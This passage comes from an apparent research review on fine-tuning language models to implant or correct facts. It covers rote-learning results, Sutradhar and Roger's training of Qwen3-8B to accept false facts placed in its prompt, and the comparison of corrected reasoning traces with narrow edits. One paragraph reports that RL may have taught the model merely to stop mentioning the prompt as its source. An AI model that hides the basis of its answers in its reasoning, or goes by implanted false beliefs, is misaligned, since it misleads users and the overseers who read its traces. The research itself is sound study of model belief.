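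Gao and colleagues also trained models on full reasoning traces instead of answers alone. Which worked better depended on the kind of change. For these realistic changes, training on answers alone was enough, and the models could use the new facts in written reasoning without ever having trained on reasoning about them. The questions a model is trained on may therefore matter more than whether the training data includes the reasoning steps.

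A little further training can also make a poorly stored fact usable. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorize invented facts with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes through the data, the model correctly answered only 36% of ordinary questions about these facts. The researchers then trained it for one pass on half of the facts, using a real question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on the other half reached 76%.

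The second stage clearly improved the model's access to facts it already knew without teaching it new ones, because the training data in that stage did not include those facts. Training on corrected traces could lead to correct direct answers in the same way.

The model still had trouble reasoning with the unlocked facts. When Wu and colleagues asked questions that combined two relations, such as a person's mother and where that person studied, thorough memorization raised accuracy from 14% to 36%, and only from 8% to 16% on a multiple-choice version. With both facts in the prompt, the model scored 95%.

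### Accepting whatever the prompt states

Document training needs a new run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact in that part of the prompt, and then tested it with false facts that were not in the training data. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in its answer or its reasoning trace.

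On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On indirect implications and estimates, the model came close to models trained on thousands of documents about the fact in question. It maintained the belief less well when a user pushed back.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the lens's output while the model answered. These words appeared often in the original model when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared hardly more often for false facts than for true ones.

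The trained model had not stored any of the test facts. It had learned to treat whatever appeared in one part of the prompt as true, which was enough to pass several tests of belief.

The learning rate, which sets how much each training example changes the weights, affected what the model learned from these documents. At the rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, the model accepted false facts only when they were in the prompt. At two higher rates, it began to assert them even when they were not in the prompt. A null result after training on corrected traces might therefore be due to a low learning rate rather than a limit of the method.

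Sutradhar and Roger then added RL that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose further on most tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. Training that targets the wording of traces can raise a belief score this way without deepening the belief.

### One corrected sentence or many varied traces

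A single corrected sentence resembles a narrow edit because it links one subject to one new answer in one setting. Narrow edits did poorly in Slocum and colleagues' tests, and repeating them in many different wordings did not consistently help. The resemblance is only in the content of the training, since AlphaEdit calculates a change to particular weights while fine-tuning adjusts them gradually. Still, replacing Sydney with Canberra as Australia's capital in one trace gives little reason to expect that the model will also change where it places the country's parliament.

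A large set of corrected traces might resemble document training more closely if the traces use the fact for different purposes. One trace could use Canberra to work out a flight time, another to identify the seat of parliament, and a third to compare the populations of capital cities. Practice at using a fact in different ways seemed to matter both for the varied documents and for Gao and colleagues' multi-step questions. A thousand traces that repeat the same sentence about Canberra would be more like the paraphrases, which improved direct answers much more than indirect use.

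Correcting an error may also take fewer examples than implanting a falsehood. Slocum and colleagues could implant a false fact more easily when the model had assigned it a higher probability before training, and that probability explained around 60% of the variation on most of their measures. Ordinary training text supports Canberra as Australia's capital, so a model that writes Sydney probably already assigns Canberra some probability. A fact missing from the original training would lack that support, but like the facts dated after the cutoff, it would have little to overwrite.

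No published experiment appears to have tested any of this on corrected traces. Gao and colleagues come closest, but they taught new facts instead of repairing faulty reasoning, and they measured recall and use without challenging the model or probing its activations. A direct test would compare training on one repeated correction with training on many varied traces that use the same fact, with the same number of tokens in each case. It would then measure all three parts of belief depth, including on questions the model must answer without writing a trace.
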